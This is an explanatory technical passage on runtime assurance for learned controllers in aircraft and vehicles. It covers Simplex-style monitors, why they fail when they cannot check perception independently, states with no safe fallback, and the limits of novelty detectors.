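Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98%. If this means that it prevents 98% of impending crashes, it misses one in 50, which is 200 times the miss rate in the example above. Such a system is well worth having for a pilot who rarely needs it. It would give much less protection if a learned controller, rewarded in training for flying low, always flew close to the terrain.

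Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft, flown over about two decades, whose controller uses a neural network to learn how the real aircraft differs from its mathematical model. A human safety pilot served as the recovery function, as is common in test programmes. These flights support using runtime assurance to test learned controllers, but not the claim that an automatic monitor can replace the pilot.

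Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) produced one of the stronger mathematical results on automatic monitors around neural networks. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* removed the need to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. In this design, the backup proposes a complete plan that ends in a safe state, and the monitor checks the plan before relying on it. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. Both the main controller and the backup can therefore be neural networks. In a case study with modelled groups of F-16s, the researchers proved that the aircraft would not collide, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model and the position data.

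Recent work builds on the Simplex architecture as an established design. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* applies it to deep learning in two use cases, and notes that engineers must design a new switching rule for each system. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make it the last line of defence in their plan for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. Their paper is a research agenda, so it shows where researchers expect safety to come from but not how well the approach performs.

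### When the monitor cannot check what the controller perceives

A monitor needs reliable information about the state of the system. In F3269, the input manager checks this information, and can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees or detect that two sensors disagree. Without such checks, the backup can cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues warn that after a navigation system failure, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

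Whether a monitor can check the controller independently depends on what the monitor must measure. Consider a network that steers an airliner along a taxiway by estimating its distance from the centreline in camera images. The monitor can measure the same distance without the camera by comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a surveyed map. If the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, the satellite position may be wrong by 2 metres, and the aircraft can drift another metre before the brakes act, the monitor must switch from the network to the brakes when the measured distance reaches 5 metres. A more accurate satellite position would let the monitor switch at a greater distance.

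A baggage cart on the taxiway is not on the map, so the monitor needs a camera, radar or laser scanner to detect it, and probably learned software to interpret the data. If the monitor uses the network's list of objects instead, it will miss every cart that the network misses. For those accidents $\beta$ is 100%, and the monitor provides no protection. It still protects against a planner that drives into a cart on the list, but the learned component must again meet the safety requirement for perception errors.

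*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, also notes that a monitor cannot access the true state of the world while the system is running. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report "unknown" when it cannot meet its stated conditions, so that other parts of the system can respond cautiously. This helps only when the software is uncertain, so it would not catch a network that confidently classifies a crouching worker as a traffic cone.

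### States without a safe fallback

The switching rule assumes that the system starts in a state from which the backup can recover, but the world can change faster than the rule allows for. The car in the switching example needs about 21 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, neither controller can stop the car in time.

Engineers can prevent this by having the monitor treat the hidden space behind the van as if someone might step out of it. The car must then be slow enough to stop within 15 metres:

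$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{14} \le 15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le 11.4\ \text{m/s, or 41 km/h}$$

The requirement now depends on an assumption about how people behave, because a monitor designed for the possibility that a person could appear anywhere at any time would never let the car move.

Some systems have no permanently safe state to fall back on. A car can stop, but in the middle lane of a motorway it may be hit from behind. The German Aerospace Center designed a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area. This is reasonable because the drone flies over unpopulated land, but it would not be reasonable over a city. Backups can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground but cross the boundary. An integrated system could search for a manoeuvre that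 avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another kind of monitor checks the input instead of the proposed action, and triggers the backup when the input is unlike anything in the training data. The National Academies recommend such a *novelty detector* for every learned component. It could catch some of the perception errors that a check on the car's motion would miss.

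These detectors are also learned. They usually compare a new input with known ones using features that a network has learned, and a network learns only the features its task requires. If it has only had to distinguish cars from lorries, it may represent little besides size. A horse-drawn cart the size of a car would then have nearly the same features as a car, and the detector would raise no alarm. Training on more varied data makes this less likely, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter.

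Testing the detector is just as difficult. Engineers can leave some known kinds of object out of training and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 19 of 20, it has caught 95% of the novelties the engineers thought to test. The National Academies find that developers cannot check before deployment whether the novelties tested are representative of those the system will encounter.

Engineers can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. At ten frames a second, one false alarm in 10,000 frames means 3.6 an hour, which would be intolerable if the car braked hard each time. The National Academies suggest milder responses, such as slowing down, moving closer for a better view, or leaving more room around an object that might move. A car that only eases off at each alarm can use a much more sensitive detector than one that makes an emergency stop.
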